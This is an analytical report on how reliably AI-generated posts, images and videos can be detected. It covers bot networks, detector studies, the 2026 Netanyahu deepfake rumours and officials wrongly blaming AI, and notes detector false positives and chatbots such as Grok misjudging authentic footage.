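Text cues can help show whether AI wrote the posts, and behavioural cues can help show whether one operator ran the accounts. Bots posted in unison from new accounts long before ChatGPT, so behaviour alone can't show that AI was involved. Nothing in the table identifies the operator. In Kirkland Lake, 140 of the 146 accounts that researchers could still examine were less than a week old on the day of the posts, and only 18% of their other posts were about Canada. This is good evidence of a single network with no special interest in Canadian politics.

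The debrief found no evidence that a party or a foreign entity had used the bot network for political purposes, but many people blamed the Conservatives. The research network used GPT-4o to sort 4,011 posts about the rally and the bots. About a third of them blamed somebody, and more than three-quarters of those blamed Poilievre or his party, which denied any involvement. In a survey, 79% of the respondents who held a party responsible named the Conservatives. CTV News' *Conservatives deny claim they are behind bot posts after Poilievre rally* quoted a commentator who brought up Russian and Chinese trolls.

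The debrief's teams disagreed about whether AI had written the posts. One team ran them through three detectors, got no conclusive answer, and declined to say that AI had written them, although the wording resembled what ChatGPT produced on request. The other was confident that a language model had written them. It guessed that the model was a weak one, such as GPT-2 or a small Llama model, because the posts were so often too long or incomplete. It conceded that a badly written prompt could cause the same fault, so the guess is weak evidence of which model was used.

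The estimated size of the network is also uncertain. The researchers identified 437 accounts and gave 7,000 as an upper bound, assuming that X had removed 98% of the accounts. They based that rate on 300 accounts in widely shared screenshots, which users were probably quickest to report. If X removed a smaller share of the others, the true total is well below 7,000.

### The fox8 botnet

Even when a phrase clearly comes from ChatGPT, it can be a poor sign that the account posting it is a bot. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter (now X) for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT used when it refused a request. They hoped to find bots whose operators had posted a refusal by mistake, much as DC Weekly's operators had left remarks in its articles. The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Yang and Menczer checked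 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were quoting or sharing ChatGPT's answers.

The two groups differed in their behaviour. Some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, whose name closely resembled that of a genuine news outlet. All three domains dated from the same two days in February 2023 and led to the same server address. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to at least one of the sites. These accounts followed each other in a dense and oddly regular pattern. A pair of them was about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair from a comparison group that had also posted the phrase. The network mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

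Of the refusals, 81% followed requests for harmful or hateful content. Yang and Menczer warn against concluding that the bots mostly produced such content, because harmful requests are the ones that ChatGPT refuses. Requests it fulfilled left no refusal message, so this figure does not include them.

The detectors of the time did badly. Botometer, a tool that scores accounts on more than 1,000 features, recognised almost none of the bots. GPTZero gave their combined tweets scores near zero. OpenAI's classifier gave high scores to the refusals, but its scores for the other tweets covered the whole range.

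Yang and Menczer then averaged the OpenAI scores for each account and compared the bots with 1,140 human accounts, whose tweets dated from years before ChatGPT. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1-score of 0.84 but still misclassified many accounts. The human accounts averaged 48.6 with a standard deviation of 9.7. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of the humans were above the threshold, along with 97% of the bots. Those two rates produce the same F1-score of 0.84.

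The method performed badly on ordinary accounts. In a random sample of 1,986 accounts from May 2023, it labelled 815 as bots, or 41%. Yang and Menczer examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60.

### Newer tests on short posts

Detectors have improved since 2023, but short posts remain hard to classify. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) compared 505,159 AI-generated posts on 11 contentious topics, such as Brexit, abortion and the war in Ukraine, with 11,000 human-written tweets from before March 2022. Some of the AI posts came from standard models by OpenAI and Meta, and others from versions the researchers had adapted to social media style. The table gives detection accuracy on posts from two versions of GPT-4o, the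 standard one and the adapted one that was hardest to detect. Guessing would score 50%.

| Who judged the posts | Standard GPT-4o | Adapted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on posts from the same version | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, as sold | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The first row describes ideal conditions, because an investigator rarely has thousands of labelled posts from the model a suspect used. The other two rows are closer to real life. The human figures come from 250 people recruited online, and experienced investigators may do better.

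Even with 71.6% accuracy, the classifier would be wrong about most of the posts it flagged in the earlier example of 10,000 posts, 2% of them by AI. If it were equally accurate on both kinds of post, it would flag 143 AI posts and 2,783 human ones, so about 5% of its flags would be right. For readers, with an accuracy of 53.9%, the share would be 2.3%, barely above the 2% expected from flagging posts at random.

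Dawkins and colleagues also measured style cues and found that emojis were by far the strongest for the standard model. In at least 92% of random pairs, the GPT-4o post contained more emojis than the human one. GPT-4o's posts were also longer and had more contractions and more uses of "I", while human posts more often linked to websites and mentioned other users. Most of these differences nearly vanished in the adapted model's posts, so a reader who relies on emojis will catch only operators who use a model without adapting it.

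Hashtags are more informative if someone looks them up. Reader Supported News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda* quotes Yang as saying that AI models often make up hashtags. One post from the network that Linvill and Warren studied used "#VoteFrankLaRose", and a search found only one other tweet with it, from 2018.

The researchers generated all the AI posts themselves, so the study can't show how many real operators use adapted models. The operators of the Reynolds and Kirkland Lake accounts apparently didn't, which is partly why people noticed the accounts. Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining analysis of the text with evidence about accounts and networks.

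The results were worse still for disaster posts, where a false alarm could mean ignoring a call for help. In September 2026, Zhou and Zhan's *CrisisFake* tested detectors on 12,000 texts in 3,000 sets. Each set contained a real post from a disaster such as Hurricane Harvey, a lightly proofread copy, an AI post that reported the same facts, and an emotional version of the AI post. OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones. Fourteen other combinations of method and language model rated a random AI post as more likely to be AI than a random human post between 40% and 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With thresholds chosen to keep false alarms rare, the best of the 14 flagged 3.6% of the AI posts and 5.5% of the human ones.

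Retraining the last stage of OSM-Det on other disaster posts raised its score on the same measure from 52% to 82%, but much of the improvement came from the way Zhou and Zhan had prepared the data. When they checked, they found that their cleaning had left a stray "RT", the old sign for a retweet, in 10.8% of the AI posts and in none of the human ones. They built a crude classifier that saw only seven surface features, including the "RT", hashtags and length. On the original human posts and the plain AI posts, it scored 78%, and the retrained detector scored 73%. When they removed most of these features and trained the detector again, its score on that comparison fell to 59%. This is a good reason to distrust any high score on a collection whose makers haven't run a similar check.

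In 7% of the sets, the plain AI post and the proofread human post were word for word the same, so no software could tell them apart from the text alone. The posts averaged 13 to 17 words, which leaves few ways to report that an earthquake in the Philippines killed 82 people. The study used a single AI model and didn't test the leading commercial detectors, so newer products may do better on the remaining posts.

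Researchers who want a reliable count therefore tend to leave out short posts. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) studied 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), which left about 9 million of 38 million, and ran Fast-DetectGPT with a very strict threshold of 0.99. The share flagged as AI-generated peaked at 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023 and never exceeded 1.3% in r/politics.

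La Cava and colleagues call their estimate very conservative and make no claim about the exact prevalence. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubles the estimate. But a strict threshold protects against false positives only if the detector's most confident classifications are correct. The results from r/teenagers give some reason for doubt, because the detector flagged comments posted there before ChatGPT existed. The researchers found that these comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and they attribute them to older text generators. A simpler explanation is that Fast-DetectGPT flags predictable text, including repetitive comments typed by people.

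This affects the headline result, since r/teenagers has the highest peak. It also affects the finding that flagged comments often got more upvotes than human ones. Seven of the 26 monthly comparisons with a significant difference come from r/teenagers, the earliest from April 2022. The data include almost a year from before ChatGPT, so the researchers could have subtracted each community's rate in that period as a baseline.

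### Real people taken for bots

Nobody knows how often people on social media wrongly accuse each other of being bots. The fox8 and disaster-post studies measured only the mistakes of the researchers' own methods.

Some bot counts can't be checked. As part of the Kirkland Lake investigation, researchers looked for bots in the comments under 171 posts by Poilievre and Trudeau. They found suspected bots under 52 of the 53 posts on X (98%) and 42 of the 118 on Facebook. The signs they used included a meme as a profile picture, frequent inflammatory political posts, and replies as short as "liar". Many real people fit that description. The researchers say it is nearly impossible to be sure about a single account without signs of coordination. The 98% is the share of X posts with at least one suspicious comment, not a measure of how many bots there were.

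Evidence that accounts belong to people may not end the suspicion. During the debate over the Voice to Parliament, an Indigenous advisory body that Australians rejected in a 2023 referendum, public figures wondered whether someone was manipulating the online discussion. Crikey's *On 'bankrolled' bot armies, the Voice to Parliament and online debate manipulation* describes data from Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology. Anonymous accounts were leading the campaign against the Voice on social media, often with hate speech, but there was no evidence that they were bots. The accusation then became that somebody was paying them.

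## Authentic material declared AI-generated during the 2026 Iran war

In a much bigger case in March 2026, many social media users mistook genuine videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, for deepfakes and concluded that he was dead. Here too, evidence that the videos were real did not end the suspicion.

The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran on 28 February. Lubell and Elwelly (2026) report in *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* that Netanyahu visited towns hit by Iranian missiles, but that journalists had little or no access and his office distributed the videos. Meanwhile, Iranian state media and pro-regime accounts spread false reports that he and other Israeli leaders had died (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip*). Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social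 media*, cites a count of 218,580 uses of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March.

Some of the supposed evidence was fake. One video, probably AI-generated, showed a man who looked like Netanyahu lying on rubble while a worker beside him vanished. Both AI fakes and false claims that authentic material was AI-generated fed the same rumour.

### The sixth finger

On 12 March Netanyahu gave his first press conference of the war, by video link. An X user posted a screenshot in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers and asked whether he was "no more". The post got nearly five million views, according to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026).

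In *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* (2026), Sarah Thompson checked a screenshot that appeared to show a sixth finger for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. In the original video from Israel's Government Press Office, Netanyahu points with both hands at 34 seconds, and a shadow briefly forms by a crease on the side of his palm. The frames just before and after show five fingers. The screenshot came from a rebroadcast with the logos of several news channels layered over the picture. In *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference* (2026), Tuquero adds that Netanyahu gestured a lot while talking to reporters and that his hands looked normal throughout.

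Extra fingers are also an outdated sign of AI, because the better generators have largely stopped producing them. Searching a whole video for flaws makes it more likely that real footage will be mistaken for AI. One minute at 25 frames per second contains 1,500 frames, so an accident of light that affects one frame in a thousand should turn up once or twice in every minute of authentic footage. If someone circulates only that frame, viewers can't compare it with the rest of the video.

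On 13 March Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the hand clearly showed six fingers, "a classic AI artifact", and that it could find no matching video from the French channel BFM TV or any other mainstream outlet. Fact-checkers had already explained the hand by then, according to *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026). The original was on the press office's YouTube channel, so Grok's failed search was not evidence that the video was fabricated. The Free Press Journal reported that Grok called the extra finger an optical illusion in other replies.

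### The café video

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf, a café on the outskirts of Jerusalem. He ordered coffee, made a pun on the Hebrew word for "dead", and held up both hands so viewers could count his fingers. NDTV (2026) reported that when users asked Grok about the video, it replied that it was "100% sure" the video was "an advanced AI deepfake".

Grok gave two reasons, neither based on the picture. The first was that nobody had reported such an event, which is unsurprising for a video posted the same day. The second was that "the original post" described the clip as unreleased AI technology. In his own caption, Netanyahu only asked, in Hebrew, what people were saying about him and told them to watch. Grok was presumably repeating the caption of a sceptic who had reposted the video, in which case it used the sceptic's claim as evidence for that same claim.

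Grok had a poor record on this kind of question. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that year's war and found inaccurate and contradictory verifications by Grok.

Meanwhile, users searched the café video and the ones that followed for flaws. The table lists the main flaws they cited, with explanations from Chowdhury and the fact-checkers.

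| Cue | Video | Why it misled people |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth finger | Press conference, 12 March | A momentary shadow on the palm |
| Coffee that stays still, a pocket that jumps | Café, 15 March | Heavy video compression |
| Coffee stains that vanish | Café, 15 March | A cut between two shots |
| Odd pixels around the cup | Café, 15 March | Strong contrast between the cup and the jacket |
| Blurred background and smooth skin | Café, 15 March | Probably a phone's portrait mode |
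| "2024" on the till screen | Café, 15 March | Low resolution (the 4K version reads 15/03/2026) |
| Ring that disappears | Outdoor meeting, 16 March | Probably dropped frames or compression blur |
| Shirt cuff that suddenly appears | Live statement, 19 March | The jacket sleeve moved when he extended his arm |

Compression accounts for several of these. The software stores a complete picture only occasionally and records the frames in between as changes from their neighbours. When the file has to be small, it drops the slightest changes first. As a result, the surface of a drink can freeze, a thin ring can dissolve into the skin, and the texture of a jacket can jump when the next complete picture arrives. Social media platforms usually compress a video again when someone uploads it, so the copies that people examine most closely are often the lowest in quality.

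Thompson twice settled a claim by finding a higher-resolution copy of the video. For *Netanyahu Video Does NOT Display 2024 Date on Coffee Shop Register* (2026), she looked at the 4K version, in which the date is briefly sharp at 57 seconds. For *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated* (2026), she compared a 490-pixel clip with the 1,080-pixel original, a live broadcast that began with several minutes of people setting up the stage.

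Even if the "2024" claim had been true, a genuine 2024 date would have meant that the video was old, not that AI was involved. The Free Press Journal reported that some edited copies of the café video also circulated with a changed date, so a few people may have read the screen correctly on a doctored copy. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told Chowdhury that people who learned that one cue was wrong moved on to the next.

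On X's Community Notes, where users add corrections to posts, one note cited the disappearing ring and wrongly called the outdoor video fake, though an earlier note, in 2024, had correctly identified the forged ChatGPT error message. When Netanyahu posted another clip on 17 March, with the American ambassador Mike Huckabee, Grok labelled it "satirical AI-generated content" in a reply to one user, NDTV reported.

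People on the other side of the war made the same kind of mistake. Conservative accounts accused *The New York Times* of manipulating a photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran celebrating Iran's new supreme leader. The Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute had found suspiciously uniform noise and flags that looked copied. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* quotes the newspaper as replying that a named photographer had taken the picture on 9 March and that the group had analysed a reposted copy that compression had altered. The newspaper was defending its own work, but its explanation is specific and fits what compression does.

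### What settled the matter

Lubell and Elwelly report that Reuters checked where and when the café video was filmed. File images of the café matched the interior in the video. Tuquero compared the video with one that a design firm had posted in September 2025 and found the same beams and shelves.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a video generator can start from a photograph of a real room. The evidence for the date is stronger. The café posted several photos and videos of the visit on the same day, so a forger would have needed the café's help and a set of pictures that agreed with one another. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, told Chowdhury that AI can't yet fabricate just any real-world scene with full consistency. The café was not neutral, since it had said it was happy to host the prime minister, but a hoax would also have had to involve an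 American ambassador and the reporters at the press conference.

Forensic analysis also suggested that the café video was authentic, but it was weaker evidence and would not have settled the question on its own. WITNESS passed the video to three independent teams, who examined lip movements, facial muscles, gaze and pixel patterns and found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. GetReal Security, a detection company, also found no sign of AI. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, although they confirmed the 2026 date on the till.

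The mistake also got into the records that researchers use to count AI misuse. An entry on the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026), classes the videos as an "AI Hazard" because they might be deepfakes. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD states that such entries are not its official views. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495* (2026) instead lists the event as a real video that Grok misclassified. A count of deepfakes that relied on the OECD entry would include an authentic video.

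### The 96.9% score

Hive, a commercial detector, gave the café video a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and users shared the result as proof. Chopra notes that other tools reached the opposite conclusion. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, suggest that a filter or light edit had blurred the background and caused the error. This is compatible with the WITNESS teams' explanation that someone had filmed in portrait mode. The company did not answer questions about the score, so nobody has confirmed the cause.

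Portrait mode uses AI to process pictures, according to GIJN, the investigative journalism network, so Hive may have detected real AI processing. But the people who shared the score treated it as evidence that AI had generated an image of the prime minister, not just blurred a wall.

Hagin argues that the standard of proof should depend on the claim, and that calling a video on an official government account AI-generated requires much stronger evidence than saying the same of a random TikTok clip. Base rates support this, since deepfakes of a leader are presumably so rare on official accounts that even a good detector's flags would mostly be false positives.

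### Five detectors and fifteen photographs

Blachez and colleagues work for NewsGuard, the company that tracks CopyCop's sites. In late April and early May 2026 they ran the most detailed check of image detectors on material from this war. They chose 15 authentic images from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and Google Earth. They then made two altered versions of each:

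- For the light edit, they asked an AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary elements in the background.
- For the heavy edit, they asked for a change of meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship or smoke rising from a nuclear facility.

The researchers used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to edit five of the images each, and cropped the watermark out of Gemini's images. They submitted all 45 images to the free or cheapest version of five detectors and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated". The table shows how many of the 15 images in each group the detectors flagged. The counts for light edits are calculated from the published percentages.

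| Detector | Authentic | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 (40%) | 14 (93%) | 12 (80%) |
| ZeroGPT | 3 (20%) | 12 (80%) | 14 (93%) |
| AI or Not | 1 (7%) | 13 (87%) | 15 (100%) |
| Hive | 0 | 4 (27%) | 11 (73%) |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 (27%) | 5 (33%) |
| All five | 10 of 75 (13.3%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |

Hive's last figure is uncertain because the article gives it as both "nine" images and 73.33%. Nine of 15 is 60%, while 73.33% of 15 is 11. If nine is correct, the total for heavy edits would be 55 of 75.

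A detector can avoid false positives by flagging very little, but it will then miss more fakes. Sightengine illustrates this trade-off. It never flagged an authentic image as fake, but it missed 10 of the 15 images whose meaning AI had changed. Its founder told NewsGuard that the basic model is meant to flag only fully generated or heavily edited images. The trade-off doesn't explain every difference between tools, because ScamAI did worse than AI or Not on both authentic and heavily edited images.

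Across all five tools, the error rate was 13% on authentic images and 24% on heavily edited ones. This agrees with a broader test in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes*, for which the reporter Stuart Thompson ran over 1,000 scans on more than a dozen detectors and chatbots. He also found that the tools recognised real images better than fake ones and that most of them missed AI edits to real photographs. Blachez and colleagues think false positives may be the more worrying error because they help people dismiss real evidence, though the test didn't measure that harm.

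The lightly edited images are hard to score because an enhanced photograph still shows a real event, but an AI tool has altered it. If these images count as authentic, the combined false positive rate rises from 13% to 38%, or 57 of 150 verdicts. If they count as AI-made, Hive and Sightengine missed most of them. Platforms that label AI content also have to decide how to classify such images.

The test included no wholly AI-generated images, so it can't show how well the tools recognise those. It also doesn't show how they handle the blurry copies that people share. ScamAI's co-founder and ZeroGPT's chief executive both told NewsGuard that low resolution, resizing or compression can cause false positives. ZeroGPT's chief executive added that news pictures from war zones often have the harsh lighting and blur that cause errors in his tool. The rates on ordinary social media copies could therefore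 be higher.

Fifteen photographs support only rough conclusions. Hive and Sightengine made no errors, but this doesn't show that they are reliable, because a detector that wrongly flagged 18% of such pictures would correctly clear all 15 about one time in twenty. ScamAI's six errors are compatible with a true error rate between about 16% and 68%. The 75 verdicts are also not independent, because they concern the same 15 pictures.

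Some differences are still fairly convincing. ScamAI and Hive disagreed on six authentic images, and ScamAI was wrong each time. If both tools were equally likely to make this kind of error, the same tool would be wrong in all six disagreements only about 3% of the time. The same calculation for ZeroGPT's three errors gives 25%, which is too high to conclude that ZeroGPT and Hive differ.

NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites and maintains a proprietary database of false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the article's suggestion that human verification should supplement the software. But it published its prompts, threshold and choice of tools, and anyone could use them to repeat the test with more pictures.

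The most useful result for the Netanyahu case may be that the tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 images. Three tools classified an AI-altered picture of an Iranian missile carrying the slogan "No Kings" as "AI-generated", and two classified it as "real". Consulting several detectors is sensible for someone who reports all the results, but it also lets people pick the answer they want. Together, the five tools wrongly flagged between six and ten of the 15 authentic images, depending on how much their errors overlapped. Someone trying to discredit one of those photographs would therefore have had a 40% to 67% chance of finding a detector that flagged it.

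### Fakes that passed as real

Many of the suspicions during the war were correct. AFP, the French news agency for which Chopra writes, had debunked more than 500 false claims by the start of April, and between a fifth and a quarter of them used AI. An AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing had more than 12 million views before it received a Community Note. After a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, an official Iranian account posted an image of a child's bloodstained backpack that AFP judged very likely to be AI-generated. The strike and the deaths were real, so correctly attributing an image to AI did not show that the event was invented.

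Chatbots are poor at recognising such fakes. For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 videos of false news events with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the visible watermarks with a free tool. They asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini two questions about each video, whether it was real and whether it was AI-generated, for a total of 40 prompts per chatbot.

| Chatbot | Failed without the watermark | Failed with the watermark |
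|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% |

Refusals to answer counted as failures, since they didn't tell the user that the video was fake. That makes the rates somewhat harsh, because a chatbot that says it can't tell hasn't misled anyone, but such responses were uncommon. ChatGPT disclosed that it couldn't detect AI content in 2.5% of the tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. When given a watermarked video, Grok attributed the footage to "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist. OpenAI confirmed to NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated.

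These results give little reason to trust Grok's "100%". In January it recognised only 5% of the fakes without a watermark, and in March it rejected at least two authentic videos. Its verdict of "AI-generated" is evidence only if it gives that verdict more often for AI videos than for real ones. NewsGuard didn't test authentic videos, so how often Grok misjudges them is unknown. But if it calls even 5% of them deepfakes, its verdict is no evidence that a video is AI-generated.

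AI tools can also fail to recognise images made with their own company's models. In late 2025, while Filipinos were searching for Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker charged in a corruption case, a picture appeared to show him in Portugal. Google's AI search mode labelled it authentic. AFP's *AI's blind spot* reports that fact-checkers found its creator, a web developer who said he had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's image generator. His admission is about the best evidence available of the picture's origin. Gemini also accepted as real a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that AFP traced to Gemini. In Stuart Thompson's test, ChatGPT failed to recognise a picture it had created moments earlier.

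An image model has no memory of the pictures it has made that another model could consult, but a company can make them identifiable by putting a hidden mark in the files. Google's is called SynthID, and Gemini has a tool that checks for it. When Chomnalez and Marchl gave Gemini five Nano Banana images without visible watermarks, it identified all five. Google told them it had announced such verification only for content made with its own AI, so the tool couldn't help with Sora.

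Chatbots are no better at judging photographs in general. AFP cites a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in which seven chatbots tried to identify the origin of 10 photojournalists' pictures, and none got it right.

### Text detectors that sell a remedy

Some AI detectors may not be detecting anything. AFP's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* describes three text detectors, JustDone AI, TextGuard and Refinely, that labelled human writing as AI-generated and then offered to "humanise" it for money. JustDone gave a human-written report on the war a score of 88% and asked for up to $9.99 for a version free of AI traces. The tools wrongly flagged every human text AFP tried, in Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and English, including passages from a 1916 Hungarian classic, and they also flagged nonsense.

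JustDone and Refinely also seemed to work without an internet connection, which AFP took as a sign that the results were scripted. This doesn't prove it, since a small program could run inside the browser. The verdicts on nonsense are stronger evidence. JustDone replied that its free version uses a lighter model and may be less precise, and TextGuard said its results were accurate "within our technology".

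A tool that flags everything as AI-written will always be right about AI text, so it can impress someone who tests it only on a chatbot's essay. Its screenshots also look just like those from a serious detector. Before Hungary's 2026 election, pro-government influencers claimed that AI had written an entire document on the opposition's campaign, and posted JustDone results as proof. AFP calls the allegation unfounded. AFP's test shows that JustDone's score is no evidence either way, though it doesn't show who or what wrote the document.

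### Screenshots as proof

People were calling authentic images AI-generated before the Iran war. In October 2023, days after Hamas's attack on Israel, Israeli government accounts posted a photograph of a charred body that they described as a baby's. The influencer Jackson Hinkle called the picture AI-generated and attached a screenshot from the AI-image detector AI or Not, as DW's *AI fakes in Israel's war against Hamas* recounts. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* that the image showed no sign of AI. Other specialists agreed that AI was probably not involved, but The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023) reports that the doubts were widespread by then. The experts' conclusion about how the image was made couldn't establish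 who had died or how.

A screenshot of a detector's score doesn't prove that anyone tested the file in question. During the 2024 American election campaign, an X user posted a video of an audio detector giving a 98% probability that a phone call from Joe Biden to Kamala Harris was AI-generated. The post had five million views, but the company behind the detector said that the user had run a different clip. Another user's screenshot showed a 92% score for a genuine photograph of a Harris rally, and nobody knows whether the detector was wrong or had been given a different picture. The forged ChatGPT error message also imitated a kind of evidence that people had learned to trust.

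Both examples come from *Disconnected from reality* (Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright, 2024), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that researches extremism and disinformation. The researchers randomly sampled 300 posts from X, YouTube and Reddit that discussed the election and mentioned AI. Users misjudged whether content was authentic in 52% of cases, and mistook authentic content for AI-generated more often than they mistook AI-generated content for authentic. Many based their judgments on hands, reflections, or lettering on objects.

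The 52% figure doesn't mean that American voters are wrong half the time, because people seldom post about whether an ordinary picture is real. The sample therefore contains mostly disputed content and users who wanted to dispute it. The 300 posts also include general complaints about AI and voice assistants, which contain no judgement about a particular item, and the study doesn't include the number of posts that the 52% refers to.

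ISD also gives two figures for how often users who judged wrongly had tried a detector or an investigative technique, 13% in its key findings and 58% in the text. Both could be right if the 13% refers to all 300 posts. In that case, 39 posts involved a failed check, about 67 contained a wrong judgement and roughly 130 contained any judgement. The margin of error on the 52% error rate would then be about nine percentage points either way. The study is reasonable evidence that wrong accusations were common in these arguments and that checking did not reliably prevent them.

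### Where detectors have the least to go on

Several news organisations checked Netanyahu's videos, with an official archive and pictures from a café to draw on. Most people whose recordings are questioned have much less to support them. WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. *TRIED*, a paper by anlen and Wojciak based on the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025, describes a "detection equity gap" between what detectors achieve technically and how useful they are in the places that most need them.

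The failures have several causes:

- **Unfamiliar sound.** In a case from Sudan's civil war, the experts' tools could not reach a conclusion about an alleged walkie-talkie conversation, because radio audio uses different frequencies from the recordings the tools had learned from. In another Sudanese case, a tool couldn't process the local language.
- **Unfamiliar faces.** Dark skin and heavy compression hindered the analysis of a Ghanaian politician's video. The experts found that popular training collections consist largely of white faces, and that content showing other people was more likely to get a "fake" label.
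- **Too little reference material.** Some tools compare a recording with verified samples of the same person. That works for a president but not for a local journalist in Venezuela with few public recordings.
- **Poor tools.** Free online detectors wrongly labelled a genuine video of a former chief minister of Yangon, in Myanmar, as fake. In Mexico, journalists tested an original photograph and a deepfake on several public detectors and got conflicting results, including one that called the original manipulated. The experts, who had better software, reached a firm conclusion.

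An error rate can't be calculated from these cases. Journalists send WITNESS the files they can't resolve themselves, so the cases are mostly hard ones, and the paper has no comparison group from richer countries. The paper does explain why a detector's advertised accuracy may not apply to a phone recording from Khartoum. The TRIED benchmark is an unscored checklist for developers and regulators that covers performance on real-world files, clear explanations, access, fairness, regular updates and how well a tool works with other verification methods.

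The paper also identifies a problem that better training data will not remove, which is that it is harder to show that a file is free of manipulation than to find manipulation. One clear artefact can expose a fake, but a file without artefacts may still be a good fake. This is why the café's own pictures did more to settle the Netanyahu case than the forensic analyses, and why some human rights groups now have their footage authenticated before anyone challenges it. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own public speech as a deepfake, WITNESS's experts confirmed that it was authentic but struggled to produce evidence of this.

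## Officials who blamed AI: two video calls and a boat strike

The Ghanaian candidate who called a video of his own speech a deepfake had an obvious reason. Politicians also blame AI for things other people did. Sometimes they are honestly mistaken and sometimes the explanation suits them, and it is often hard to tell which. In three cases between 2021 and 2025, officials blamed AI on very little evidence.

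### A false Volkov on Zoom

On 22 April 2021 Rihards Kols, chair of the Latvian parliament's foreign affairs committee, wrote on Facebook that someone had tricked him. In March he had held a video call with a man he took for Leonid Volkov, chief of staff to the imprisoned Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He posted two pictures side by side, one of the real Volkov and one supposedly of the impostor. The Moscow Times' *‘Deepfake’ Navalny Aide Targets European Lawmakers* (2021) quotes him saying he had suspected nothing until Ukrainian colleagues reported a similar call. Politicians in Estonia, Lithuania and Britain had also spoken to a fake Volkov, and Latvian television had interviewed one.

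The claim that AI was involved seems to have started with Volkov himself. He reposted the pictures the same day, blamed two Russian pranksters, and wrote "Welcome to the deep-fake era." He called it a deepfake because the face looked like his own. The next day Kols and his counterparts from Lithuania and Estonia issued a statement about operations that used "manipulated and artificial intelligence (AI) generated media". Dutch MPs had taken a call from the impostor on 21 April, and NL Times' *Dutch MPs in video conference with deep fake imitation* (2021) reported that the MPs had been looking at a moving image created by AI. The report relied on the parliament's registry, which could find out that the caller was not Volkov, but it is hard to see how the registry could have known what produced the picture.

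Volkov's post was therefore right about who was responsible but probably wrong that they had used AI. The pranksters were Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, known as Vovan and Lexus, who had previously fooled Justin Trudeau and Boris Johnson. They have had a show on Russian state television but deny any official link to the Kremlin. In The Verge's *‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters*, published on 30 April, they said that Stolyarov, who looks a bit like Volkov, had put on make-up and chosen obscure camera angles. "I just had some brushes and some colors and that was enough," Stolyarov said. Few of the targets knew Volkov's face or voice well because he had rarely sought meetings with Western politicians.

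The word of two professional hoaxers is weak evidence, and they benefit from the make-up story because it makes their victims look sillier. They showed The Verge some of their correspondence with the targets, but this proves only that they arranged the calls. The best reason to believe them is that their story explains why the picture Volkov took for a deepfake looked so much like him, which had puzzled him. They said they had used a frame from a genuine video of him as their account's profile picture.

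Nobody seems to have produced technical evidence of a deepfake. The commentator Gerald Holubowicz was already asking for hard evidence on 25 April, in a post that Journalism.design reproduces. According to The Moscow Times, one of the pranksters had denied using a filter by 23 April, a day before the Dutch story appeared.

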